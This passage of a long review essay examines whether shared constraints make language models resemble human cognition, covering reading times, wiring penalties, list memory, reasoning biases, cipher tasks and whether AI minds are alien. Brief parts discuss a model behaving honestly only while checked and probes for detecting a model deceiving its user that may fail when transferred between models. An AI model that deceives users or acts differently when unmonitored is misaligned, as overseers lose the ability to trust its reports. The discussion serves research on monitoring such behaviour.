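ALiBi did worse than the ordinary model in all three settings with two-layer networks. Clark and colleagues had also trained a two-layer network on about two billion tokens from the same collection of web text, so this is close to a failed replication. The studies differed in network design, length of training and the other predictors in the regression, any of which could explain the different results. If the effect depends on such choices, it has the same weakness as the grid cells that appeared only with particular training targets.

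The evidence is better that limited memory produces one specific human difficulty. People sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because they take "table" as the subject, and large models make this kind of error much less often. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) describes a network with a single attention head, which limits its ability to retrieve several earlier words at once. Distracting nouns affected its surprisal, as they affect people's reading times. This limit matches the human one more closely than forgetting by distance does, because the difficulty comes from competition between words, not from how far back they appeared.

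Competing tasks can affect large models too. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), several models relied more on plausibility and less on grammar when they had to do arithmetic while interpreting a sentence. A reader who relies on plausibility might take "the boy threw the ball the dog" to mean that the dog got the ball. The same arithmetic expressions had less effect when the models didn't have to solve them. The pattern varied between models, but it suggests that some have a processing limit even though they can access every word.

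### A deadline for the eyes

Time pressure is another possible reason larger models fit reading times worse. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain needs at least 110 of those to prepare the next eye movement. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, calculate that the brain starts preparing to leave a typical word no more than about 450 milliseconds after the eyes reached the previous one. That is too early for the brain to have worked out the full meaning of the preceding text. They propose that reading speed depends mainly on simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another.

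They first predicted reading times from counts alone, using collections of up to trillions of tokens. The frequencies of single words and word pairs correlated best with reading times, and longer sequences did progressively worse. They then examined three families of language models at many points in training. The more closely a model's surprisal matched that of word pairs, the better it predicted how long readers first stayed on a word. Across models and training stages, the correlation between this match and the fit to reading times was 0.97 or higher in every family, on both sets of eye-tracking data. In one family, models most resembled word-pair statistics after about two billion tokens, which was also when they best fit reading times.

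This would explain, without reference to memory, why larger models fit reading times worse. A person and a model may both be able to use the whole context, but only the person has to move on within a quarter of a second. Michaelov and Levy also cite evidence that stronger models better predict some other measures of language processing, so the worse fit to reading times doesn't mean that larger models are less human-like in general.

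The short windows that Bu and colleagues tested should then have helped, but they did the most harm. One reason may be that Bu and colleagues accounted for word length and frequency before adding surprisal, whereas Michaelov and Levy used plain correlations. Common words are short and quick to read, which raises the plain correlation for a model with simple statistics. Another possible reason is that, at the small scale Bu and colleagues used, models that predicted text better still had a better fit, and a window of a few tokens makes prediction worse.

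Researchers could test the effect of time pressure by showing people one word at a time at a fixed pace and then asking them to press a key when they are ready for the next. Slowing the pace should make their responses fit larger models better if time pressure is responsible, and worse if forgetting is, because people would have longer to forget the earlier words.

### Paying for connections

Brains also have to fit inside a body. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay on the limits of human intelligence, mentions constraints from energy, heat, slow signals over long distances and the width of the birth canal. Cortical neurons can't shrink much further, because random openings of their ion channels would make them fire. Computer chips have wires and produce heat too, but the units of an ordinary language model have no positions in space, and its training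 doesn't penalise long connections.

Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues added such a penalty in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* (2023). They placed the units of a recurrent network in three-dimensional space and trained it on a simple inference task. In simplified form, training minimised

task error + *λ* Σ |*w*ᵢⱼ| *d*ᵢⱼ,

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between two units, *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and *λ* sets the price of wiring. A connection that spans five steps costs five times as much as an equally strong one between neighbours. The full penalty also takes account of how easily signals can travel between two units by other routes.

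The networks developed several features of primate brains together. They formed modules, with dense connections inside each module and a few long shortcuts between modules. Units with similar functions ended up near each other. Individual units also responded to mixtures of task variables, which Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues describe as an energy-efficient code.

The modules seem to be a response to the penalty on long connections rather than to the demands of the task. When *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) imposed modular or shortcut-rich wiring on recurrent networks without a distance penalty, the networks' performance did not change.

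A newer study, *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, gave network units the positions of real brain regions. Only networks embedded in space predicted people's fMRI activity during the task, and they needed the true arrangement of regions, not just any smooth one. This is good evidence that geometry matters, but the researchers took the arrangement from the brain, so they built in part of the similarity.

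### Nouns and verbs on a grid

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, applied a related constraint to a language model about the size of GPT-2 Small. They put the 784 units of each layer on a 28 by 28 grid and added a penalty to the usual training on next-word prediction:

spatial penalty = ½(1 − *r*).

Here *r* is the correlation, over pairs of units, between how close two units are and how similarly they respond. The penalty is zero when *r* = 1. It stands in for the length of wiring, because neurons that respond similarly tend to need connections to each other.

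The human cortex has some patches that respond more to nouns and others that respond more to verbs. Rathi and colleagues measured this clustering with Moran's *I*, which is close to 1 when neighbouring points have similar values and close to 0 when values are scattered at random. The brain map scored 0.96. They also blurred the models' maps to imitate fMRI, which averages over many neurons.

| Model | Before blurring | After blurring |
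|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Same model without the penalty | 0.11 | 0.60 |

Blurring alone raises the ordinary model's score from 0.11 to 0.60, so much of the apparent match after blurring is a measurement artefact. The difference before blurring is more informative, although a high score is unsurprising even there because the penalty rewards clusters of some kind. But the penalty doesn't specify which words the clusters should separate. TopoLM's clusters distinguished concrete nouns from concrete verbs (0.80) much better than abstract nouns from abstract verbs (0.23), in line with an earlier brain study.

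The brain's language areas respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, but the language units in TopoLM and the ordinary model did not. TopoLM also has a separate map for each layer rather than one continuous sheet like the cortex.

*Topoformer* (2025) imposes the constraint through local connections instead of a penalty, and it also produced spatial clusters. But when Rathi and colleagues tested a Topoformer, they found no reliable noun and verb clusters. That model was trained on less text and had a simpler attention mechanism, so local connections may not be the reason. Rathi and colleagues had also tuned the weight of the penalty in their own model, because a low weight gave too little spatial order and a high one harmed performance.

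The wiring penalty made little difference to how well the model's activity predicted brain recordings. The average correlation was 0.78 with the penalty and 0.80 without it. Scores on a grammar test fell from 0.76 to 0.71, while scores on a set of other language tasks rose from 0.65 to 0.68. The penalty apparently affects where a network keeps its information much more than what information it has.

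### Remembering a list

People who hear a list remember the beginning and the end better than the middle. Some AI systems produce the same U-shaped curve. *The Interference Gap* (2026) used lists of 20 items to compare people with two systems that retrieve stored text for a language model to read.

| Position in the list | People | DPR | HippoRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| 10 | 52.1% | 61.4% | 68.9% |
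| 20 | 84.7% | 68.3% | 78.1% |

People and both systems do worst in the middle, but people do best at the end and the systems do best at the beginning. Reporting only a U-shape would hide this difference.

Language models can show the serial position curve without a separate retrieval system. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) gave Pythia models lists of 20 facts about who had what. All of them recalled early facts better, and the advantage for late facts was clearer in larger models. If a shortage of memory caused the curve, it should presumably be weaker in larger models.

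*Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that language models also used information worst when it was in the middle of a long text. This is surprising because a transformer's attention can reach any position equally well. *The Interference Gap* suggests that early tokens attract more than their share of attention, which would explain why DPR favours the beginning. But attention can't be the whole explanation, because *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found a U-shaped curve in Falcon Mamba 7B, which has no attention and carries a compressed memory forward. It is still unclear whether Falcon Mamba's advantage for late items comes from decay or from another feature of its design.

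People remember the first and last items on a list better than the middle ones, but the two advantages have different causes. Someone who counts backwards for half a minute after hearing a list loses most of the advantage for the last items but keeps it for the first ones, which they have had more chances to rehearse. A language model does not rehearse a list as it reads, so its advantage for early items must have another cause. The advantage might come indirectly from human memory. Writers tend to put important points at the beginning and end, partly because readers remember them there, and a model trained on such text could learn to rely on those positions.

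Researchers could test whether the training text causes the curve by training a model on text in which useful information is equally likely to appear anywhere. If the curve remained, the network's design would be the more likely cause. They could also add unrelated text after the list, which would be like having people count backwards before recall. If the model then lost its advantage for late items, as people do, the resemblance would extend beyond the shape of the curve.

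How much a word's position affects memory also depends on the test. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model recognised every word from 12-word lists, whatever its position. People's recognition also varies less with position than their recall does, but the model's recall was nearly perfect too. After a list such as "bed, rest, awake", people often believe they also heard "sleep", and the models likewise tended to recognise related words that were not on the list. The models had not run out of memory, and they probably made this error because they represent related words similarly.

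### Which features need a limit

The evidence that a human feature depends on a resource limit is clearest for physical layout. Modules, noun patches and verb patches appeared when researchers penalized distance, and were weak or absent in comparable networks without the penalty. Confusion between competing nouns probably also depends on a resource limit, although the evidence comes from fewer models.

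Language models show other human-like features without the human limits that might explain them. They space numbers logarithmically although they don't need to conserve metabolic energy, predict brain activity about as well with or without a penalty on wiring, and falsely recognise related words even though their recall is almost perfect. All three features could come from the statistics of text, which people and models share. Efficient energy use may still explain why brains have these features, but finding them in a language model is not evidence for that explanation.

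Reading speed is the main unsettled case. People and large models clearly differ, as Griffiths's argument predicts, but adding forgetting to the models does not reliably remove the difference. Until researchers find a limit that reliably removes it, they can't tell whether people differ from models because people know less, forget more or have less time.

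## Predicting how a trained model will behave

To predict a model's behaviour from its likeness to people, we have to infer that a shared constraint leads both to form similar representations, that both process those representations in similar ways, and that they therefore behave alike. We might also infer that they pursue similar goals. Any of these inferences can fail even when the one before it holds.

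The link from constraint to representation has the best evidence. For example, changing the number base changed the wave-like representations in networks trained on addition, and penalizing long connections led networks to form modules.

Researchers have tested the link from representation to computation less often. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025) compared 17 language models with brain signals from people listening to ten hours of an audiobook, to test whether similar representations come from a similar sequence of computations. Their title indicates that they do in larger models with more context. But two systems can go through similar stages and still do different things at each one. For example, Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle but counts them by ordinary addition.

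A model's representations don't always predict its behaviour. Some models encoded which of two numbers was larger but still gave the wrong answer. The last step, inferring goals from behaviour, is the hardest to test, because someone who values honesty and someone who expects to be checked will give the same answers until the checks stop.

People usually predict a model's behaviour from what a person would do or from what its training rewarded, rather than reasoning through every step.

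### Reasoning from human psychology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, describes the everyday version of the first method in *Humans in Funny Suits*. People don't understand each other's brains well enough to calculate what someone else will do, so they use their own brain as a stand-in and ask what they would do in that person's place. This works because human brains are so alike, and Yudkowsky argues that it fails for a mind built differently.

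Psychologists use a more careful method. They give a model tests on which people make well-known errors, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid, because the conclusion follows from the premises, but it sounds wrong. "All roses are plants; some plants are red; so some roses are red" is invalid but sounds right. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) calls this tendency a content effect. According to its review of earlier work, Lampinen and colleagues found content effects in language models in 2024, both on arguments like these and on the Wason selection task, a well-known test of reasoning about rules. Another group later found them with other rules of logic.

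The problem was still common enough in 2026 for a research competition to penalise it. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

A program with an accuracy of 90 scores 90 if believability doesn't influence its answers. A content effect of 1 lowers the score to 53, and a content effect of 5 lowers it to 32.

There is also some evidence about the cause, cited in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026). Kim and colleagues traced the parts of a model that handle such arguments and found that the models had learned a way of reasoning that didn't depend on the content, but that it was entangled with their knowledge of the world. *FregeLogic* describes a circuit of this kind, in which some attention heads pass along the information needed for the conclusion while others add what the model has learned about the world.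 A model can therefore have the right method and still get a wrong answer. Tracing a model can't show whether people's errors have a similar cause.

Predictions from human psychology have done less well on newer models. Binz and Schulz found several human-like errors when they gave GPT-3 classic test questions. But *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that many of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were not the ones people give. Some came from calculation mistakes, and some came after correct reasoning. The paper also reports that the latest commercial models, when given classic tests, did not make the errors found in earlier studies.

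*DERELAB* (2026) found the opposite for confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to a belief when new evidence goes against it. It tested models on conclusions that hold by default but have exceptions, then changed the evidence. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. One of the two non-significant results depended on the order of the questions.

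These two results may be compatible. The classic tests are famous, so a recent model's training data probably includes both the questions and explanations of the trap. *DERELAB* generates its own problems, which can't have been in that data. A model that passes a famous test may have learned about that test and still have the tendency that causes the error.

But the details of *DERELAB*'s results don't look very human either. On problems with conflicting sources, distractors and chains of exceptions, the measure of bias was 0.935 for GPT-5.1 and 0.668 for GPT-5-mini. On simpler problems about what members of a category inherit from it, it was only 0.246 and 0.003. Someone who knew that people have confirmation bias would still not have predicted that GPT-5-mini would show a strong bias on one kind of problem and almost none on the other. *DERELAB* attributes the difference to how many chances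 each kind of problem gives a model to stick with its first answer.

Later stages of training can also change a model's biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites one study in which the intuitive errors of earlier GPT models were weaker or absent in ChatGPT, and another in which training a model to follow instructions gave it new biases. In a comparison of many models on eight biases, between 18 and 57 per cent of answers were consistent with a bias. Two models trained to reason at length, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were less affected by how a question was framed, but no less affected by the other biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* adds that such studies do not always distinguish a model that lacks a bias from one that errs in the opposite direction. If people overestimate a quantity, a model that underestimates it is no more accurate, but averaging over many questions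 could make it look unbiased.

### Reasoning from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) start from the problem a system developed to solve, and use an example from biology. Clark's nutcracker, a bird, hides thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again. Scrub jays are related but depend much less on stored seeds. From this alone, one would expect the nutcracker to have better spatial memory, and in experiments it does.

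Language models are trained to predict the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions from this. A model should do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones. It should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer. It should also do better when the input is probable, but this effect should be smaller.

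They tested the predictions on eleven tasks with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". A shift of 13 is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2, because people use it in forums to hide spoilers and hints. Someone who can undo one shift can undo the other, but both models did much better with 13.

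McCoy and colleagues varied how probable the answer was by using three sets of sentences. They took 100 sentences from a news site, made a less probable set by replacing some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, and made an even less probable set by shuffling the words of the second. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Probable answer: 51% | Improbable answer: 13% |
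| Reverse the order of words | Probable answer: 97% | Improbable answer: 53% |
| Encode a sentence with a shift of 13 | Probable input: 21% | Improbable input: 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |

The same thing happened in arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When it had to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

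Bayes' rule explains why probability matters even when only one answer is right:

*P*(answer | input) ∝ *P*(input | answer) × *P*(answer).

The first term on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded text, and the second measures how common the answer is as a piece of writing. If a model knew the cipher perfectly, every wrong answer would have a fit of zero, so the second term would have no effect. In the following invented example, the model's knowledge is slightly imprecise.

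| Candidate answer | Fit with the coded text | Relative frequency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right but unusual sentence | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong but ordinary sentence | 0.01 | 200 | 2 |

The wrong sentence comes out as the most probable. GPT-4 made such errors, decoding "Copyright Users" as "Prophetic Users" and the odd name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". McCoy and colleagues claim only that the problem a model has to solve takes the form of this multiplication, not that the model carries it out.

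If a better model reduces the wrong sentence's fit from 0.01 to 0.001, that sentence's product falls to 0.2 and the right answer scores higher. This suggests that the effect should disappear on tasks a model has mastered and return on tasks hard enough to cause errors. McCoy and colleagues accept this. They asked for answers directly, although they knew that working step by step can raise accuracy greatly, because they wanted to compare easy and hard versions of a task, not find the limit of what models can do.

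Their percentages come from models several generations old, and no one seems to have published a repeat on the models of 2026. A repeat would need longer messages or stranger ciphers to produce enough mistakes. It should also test whether the wrong answers are, on average, more probable as text than the right ones, as they should be if the theory still holds for models that reason at length.

Content effects can't show which method is better, because both methods predict them. A reader who reasons from human behavior expects a model to accept believable conclusions, and so does one who reasons from text prediction, because believable sentences are more common in text. The ciphers are more informative. People might also guess at a half-decoded message, but nothing in human psychology suggests that someone who can shift letters by 13 would struggle to shift them by 2.

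McCoy and colleagues extend the argument for convergence to constraints that people and models don't share, which lets them predict differences as well as similarities. Their analysis leaves out instruction training because it is much shorter than training on text prediction. But the biases that appeared or disappeared after instruction training suggest that predicting a finished chatbot's behavior requires accounting for this training.

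### Moving a probe from one model to another

If two models converge on the same representations, a probe that detects some property in one might also work in the other. The same might be true of a steering direction, which is a pattern that researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour.

Some results make this plausible. Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, cites work in which researchers joined parts of separately trained models that had the same or similar designs and data. Jha and colleagues' translator could match many embeddings between text models without paired examples. Neither result directly tests whether a probe or steering direction transfers, but simple algebra shows what such a transfer needs.

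Suppose the two models are weakly aligned, so that an affine map turns model A's activity *x* into model B's activity *y*:

*y* = *Mx* + *c*.

Probes and steering directions need different translations between models. If an activation *x* in model A corresponds to *y* = *Mx* + *c* in model B, a probe that computes *w* · *x* in model A has to compute *w* · *M*⁻¹(*y* − *c*) in model B, while a steering direction *v* in model A becomes *Mv* in model B.

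For example, suppose A and B each have two units and differ only in that B's first unit is twice as active as A's. A probe that adds the two units in A has weights (1, 1), and it needs weights (½, 1) to give the same reading in B. Pushing A's activity by (1, 1) corresponds to pushing B's by (2, 1). Pushing B's activity along its probe weights, (½, 1), would instead correspond to pushing A's by (¼, 1), which mostly changes the second unit. A translated probe can therefore read a property perfectly even when pushing activity along its weights is a poor way to change that property.

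The alignment also has to cover the property being predicted. In the earlier example of five items on a line, most neighbours were the same in both models. But a cut-off at 5.5, which separates animals from vehicles in the vision network, puts the horse with the vehicles in the language model. Similarity between neighbours holds up best in comparisons between large models, but it isn't enough for the same probe to work on both.

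Jha and colleagues' translator often failed on medical records. A probe transferred to a new model to detect something rare, such as signs that the model is deceiving its user, could also fail, even if it worked well on ordinary text. Researchers would therefore have to test it on examples of the rare behaviour in the new model, which they are least likely to have. If they did have them, they could train a new probe instead.

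### Are AI minds alien?

The case for using human psychology to predict AI behavior depends on how similar the two kinds of mind are. Yudkowsky argues that humans occupy a tiny part of a vast space of possible minds. He writes that a person may have more in common with a petunia than one AI design has with another, because all humans share one brain design while "AI" covers every other design that anyone might build.

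The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replies in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that nobody picks a mind at random from the space of possible minds, and that doing so would be bizarre and difficult. That seems right, though incomplete. Predictions should depend on which minds training can produce, and we can infer little about that from the size of the whole space.

Pope gives two reasons to expect those minds to be fairly human. The first is that few ways of learning work well. Brains and language models both learn mostly by predicting what they will encounter next, and less from reward, even though most of the models' engineers were not trying to copy the brain. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) make the related point that language systems built on explicit rules could handle narrow problems but not the way meaning depends on context, which language models handle through statistical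 learning. Pope's second reason is that most training data come from people.

Jacob Cannell's argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) relies more on the training data. In distillation, engineers train one network to imitate another using the second network's inputs and outputs. Cannell argues that training on the internet partly distils human minds, and that this is why language models share human biases and have trouble multiplying large numbers. Cannell therefore considers it irrelevant how much possible minds could vary.

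Pope's first reason is an argument from convergence, while Pope's second reason and Cannell's argument are about inheritance. If models are human-like because few ways of learning work, a capable model trained entirely on weather records or its own experiments should still resemble a brain. But if they are human-like because people wrote their training data, the resemblance should fade as developers replace human text with other material.

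Pope's evidence for convergence is weaker than it looks. Besides the joined models, Pope cites an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters that researchers trained by adjusting only 40 numbers, and infers that training explores a very small part of the space of minds. But the number of dimensions doesn't determine how different two points can be. For example, a thermostat's single dial can make a house freezing or stifling. Both results also compare networks with similar designs and data, so they can't show how close any network is to a person.

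Rob Bensinger responds to the argument from human data in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). In Bensinger's view, a system doesn't need to be human to model humans well, just as it doesn't need to be a cloud to model clouds, and most ways of imitating people very well would involve an unfamiliar process. The cipher results give this some support. GPT-4 wrote English like a person, but its accuracy on ciphers, a mechanical task, depended on how likely the answer was as English text.

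Critics in the discussion that followed also objected that the argument from similar learning would wrongly predict brain-like internals in some systems. Their example was a predictor with unlimited computing power that weighs every possible explanation of its data. It could receive the same data as a person, have the same goal of predicting what comes next, and use a perfect version of the statistical reasoning that brains supposedly approximate, yet nobody would expect its internals to resemble a cortex. A defender of convergence replied that such a predictor would simulate human brains, since they produced part of its data, but the part of the system that makes its plans need not be one of those simulations.

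The objection works against any argument for convergence that relies only on shared data and a shared task. The full argument also requires limited resources, so in principle an objection based on an unlimited predictor does not apply to it. But a defender would still have to show that a model's limits are similar enough to a brain's to lead to the same solution.

General claims that models are "human-like" or "alien" are not much help in predicting how a particular model will behave, because the same model can fit either description depending on the test. For example, a model can sort colours much as people do but fail at a cipher in a way that few people would.

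The two sides disagree less about goals than their argument about minds suggests. Some who expect similar representations accept that systems with identical knowledge of the world could have different goals and even fight each other, as people do. Cannell thinks distillation makes human-like AI the likely outcome and defeats the case that AI will be unaligned by default, but also calls AI dangerous "for we are dangerous". An AI that copied human goals perfectly could still have the goals of a tyrant.

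### A prediction about dates

Dates illustrate how to predict a model's behaviour from a proposed constraint, in this case how often text mentions each year. People presumably write more about recent years than distant ones, so efficient coding predicts that a model will distinguish more finely among recent years. If mentions of a year are inversely proportional to its distance from the present, the theory predicts a scale based on the logarithm of that distance.

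Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Other Mind*, looked for such a scale. They asked 12 language models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, which made a million ratings for each model. For two years *i* and *j* on the same side of the present, they compared the ratings with the distance

*d*(*i*, *j*) = |log|2025 − *i*| − log|2025 − *j*||.

The table compares this with the ordinary logarithmic scale for numbers, using natural logarithms.

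| Years | Ordinary logarithmic distance | Distance measured from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 and 2015 | 0.0050 | 0.69 |
| 1815 and 1825 | 0.0055 | 0.05 |

The two ten-year gaps are nearly the same size on the ordinary scale, but on the scale measured from 2025, the recent gap is 14 times as large. The scale measured from 2025 fitted the ratings best in most of the models, and the pattern was clearer in larger ones. When the prompt described the same digits as numbers instead of years, the ordinary scale fitted best for most models, so the effect depends on treating the digits as dates.

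The representations showed a similar pattern. Li and colleagues found units that responded more strongly to "Year: 1874" than to "Number: 1874". In several models, these units' average activity was lowest for years near the present and rose for years further into the past or future. In one layer of the largest Qwen model, the logarithm of a past year's distance from 2025 explained about 76 per cent of the variance in the units' activity.

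Using the result for a prediction requires that people and models share the constraint, and they share it only in part. Both read more about recent years, but people also live through them. Li and colleagues looked for the pattern in training text with embedding models. These are also trained networks, so the pattern could come from their training as well as from the text. Counting how often each year appears in a large collection of text would be more direct.

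The position of the present is also uncertain. Li and colleagues fixed it at 2025 because letting it vary gave results they couldn't interpret. A separate method, looking for the years a model distinguished most sharply, gave 2010 for the largest Llama model, 2020 for the largest Qwen model and 2024 for GPT-4o. Dates slightly before the end of the training text would make sense if people keep writing about a year long after it is over.

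Researchers could test whether the scale affects a model's answers by asking it to date passages that don't mention a year. If the scale does affect them, the model's typical error should grow in proportion to a passage's age. A model that is off by 4 years on passages from 20 years ago should be off by about 40 years on passages from 200 years ago. The researchers would first have to rewrite every passage in the same modern English, or the model could rely on old spelling and vocabulary.

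Years that appear unusually often in text allow a sharper prediction. If the training text mentions the mid-1940s more than the mid-1950s, the model should be better at telling 1944 from 1946 than 1954 from 1956. If its scale depended only on distance from the present, it would be better at telling the later pair apart.

Changing the constraint would be the strongest test. A model trained only on text written before 1950 should distinguish most finely between years shortly before 1950. Telling an ordinary model that the year is 2100 should hardly change which years it distinguishes most finely, if that depends on how often its training text mentions each year. A person who had lived until 2100 would presumably distinguish most finely between later years.

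Several results would count against the prediction. If errors were the same size for passages of every age, the scale would not be affecting the model's answers, even if it appeared clearly in the model's activity. If errors grew with age but were no smaller for the heavily discussed 1940s, the frequency of years would be the wrong constraint. And if the model trained on text from before 1950 still separated the years around 1900 most sharply, although its text mentioned the 1940s far more often, the explanation would fail even for models, without any comparison with people.
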